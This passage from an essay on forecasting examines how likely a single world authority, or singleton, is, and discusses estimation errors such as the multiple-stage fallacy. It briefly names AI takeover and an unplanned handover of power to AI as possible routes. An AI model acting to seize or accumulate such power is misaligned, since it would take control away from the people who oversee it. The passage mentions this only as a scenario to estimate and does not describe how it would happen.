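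Another mistake is to count a partial agreement as a singleton. Kokotajlo's estimate of 5 to 20 percent is only for a deal like Plan A, which would need further steps to become a singleton. If the deal had a 50 percent chance of lasting until 2040, and then a 30 percent chance of turning into one permanent authority, the chance of a singleton by this route would be between 0.75 and 3 percent. The play-money market has a similar problem, because a superintelligence could be more powerful than the American government and still lose to an alliance of all governments.

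A singleton could be likely even if one path to it is unlikely. Besides the AI path, it could come about through conquest without advanced AI, a treaty that gradually became a world government, or a slow handover to AI that nobody planned. If each of these four paths had a 3 percent chance and no two could happen together, the total would be 12 percent. Bostrom's estimate includes all such possibilities.

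It also includes all future centuries. A singleton with a 1 percent chance of forming each century would have a 63 percent chance of forming within 10,000 years. Someone who expects one eventually and someone who expects none by 2100 may therefore agree. But this calculation assumes that civilisation survives and that the chance per century doesn't fall, which it would if people spread too far through space to unite.

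Splitting a path into many steps tends to make its estimated probability too low. In August 2015, the forecaster Nate Silver named six stages that Donald Trump had to survive to win the Republican nomination. He gave Trump a 50 percent chance at each, or about 2 percent overall, and Trump won it. Yudkowsky calls this error the multiple-stage fallacy. Passing the early stages would have been strong evidence that Trump could pass the later ones, so his chances at those stages should have been well above 50 percent. People also tend to avoid estimates close to 100 percent, even for steps that are nearly certain once the earlier ones have happened.

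Dividing a step into smaller ones can have the same effect. If someone thinks a step has a 50 percent chance, but splits it into five conditions and gives each an 80 percent chance, the result falls to 33 percent without any new evidence. Making a similar list for the opposite outcome is a useful check. To still be multipolar in 2100, the world must also avoid many things, including conquest, an AI takeover and a world federation. If there were eight of these and the world had a 90 percent chance of avoiding each, its chance of avoiding them all would be only 43 percent.

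Some steps may be unnecessary, or may allow more than one attempt. Enhanced people could form a singleton even if one group gained a dominating lead, though this would no longer be the synchronised path. If one AI project loses its lead in 2030, another may gain one in 2045, so an estimate for the AI path should include every attempt before the deadline. An enhancement programme that has to wait for children to grow up would have time for only one or two attempts before 2100.
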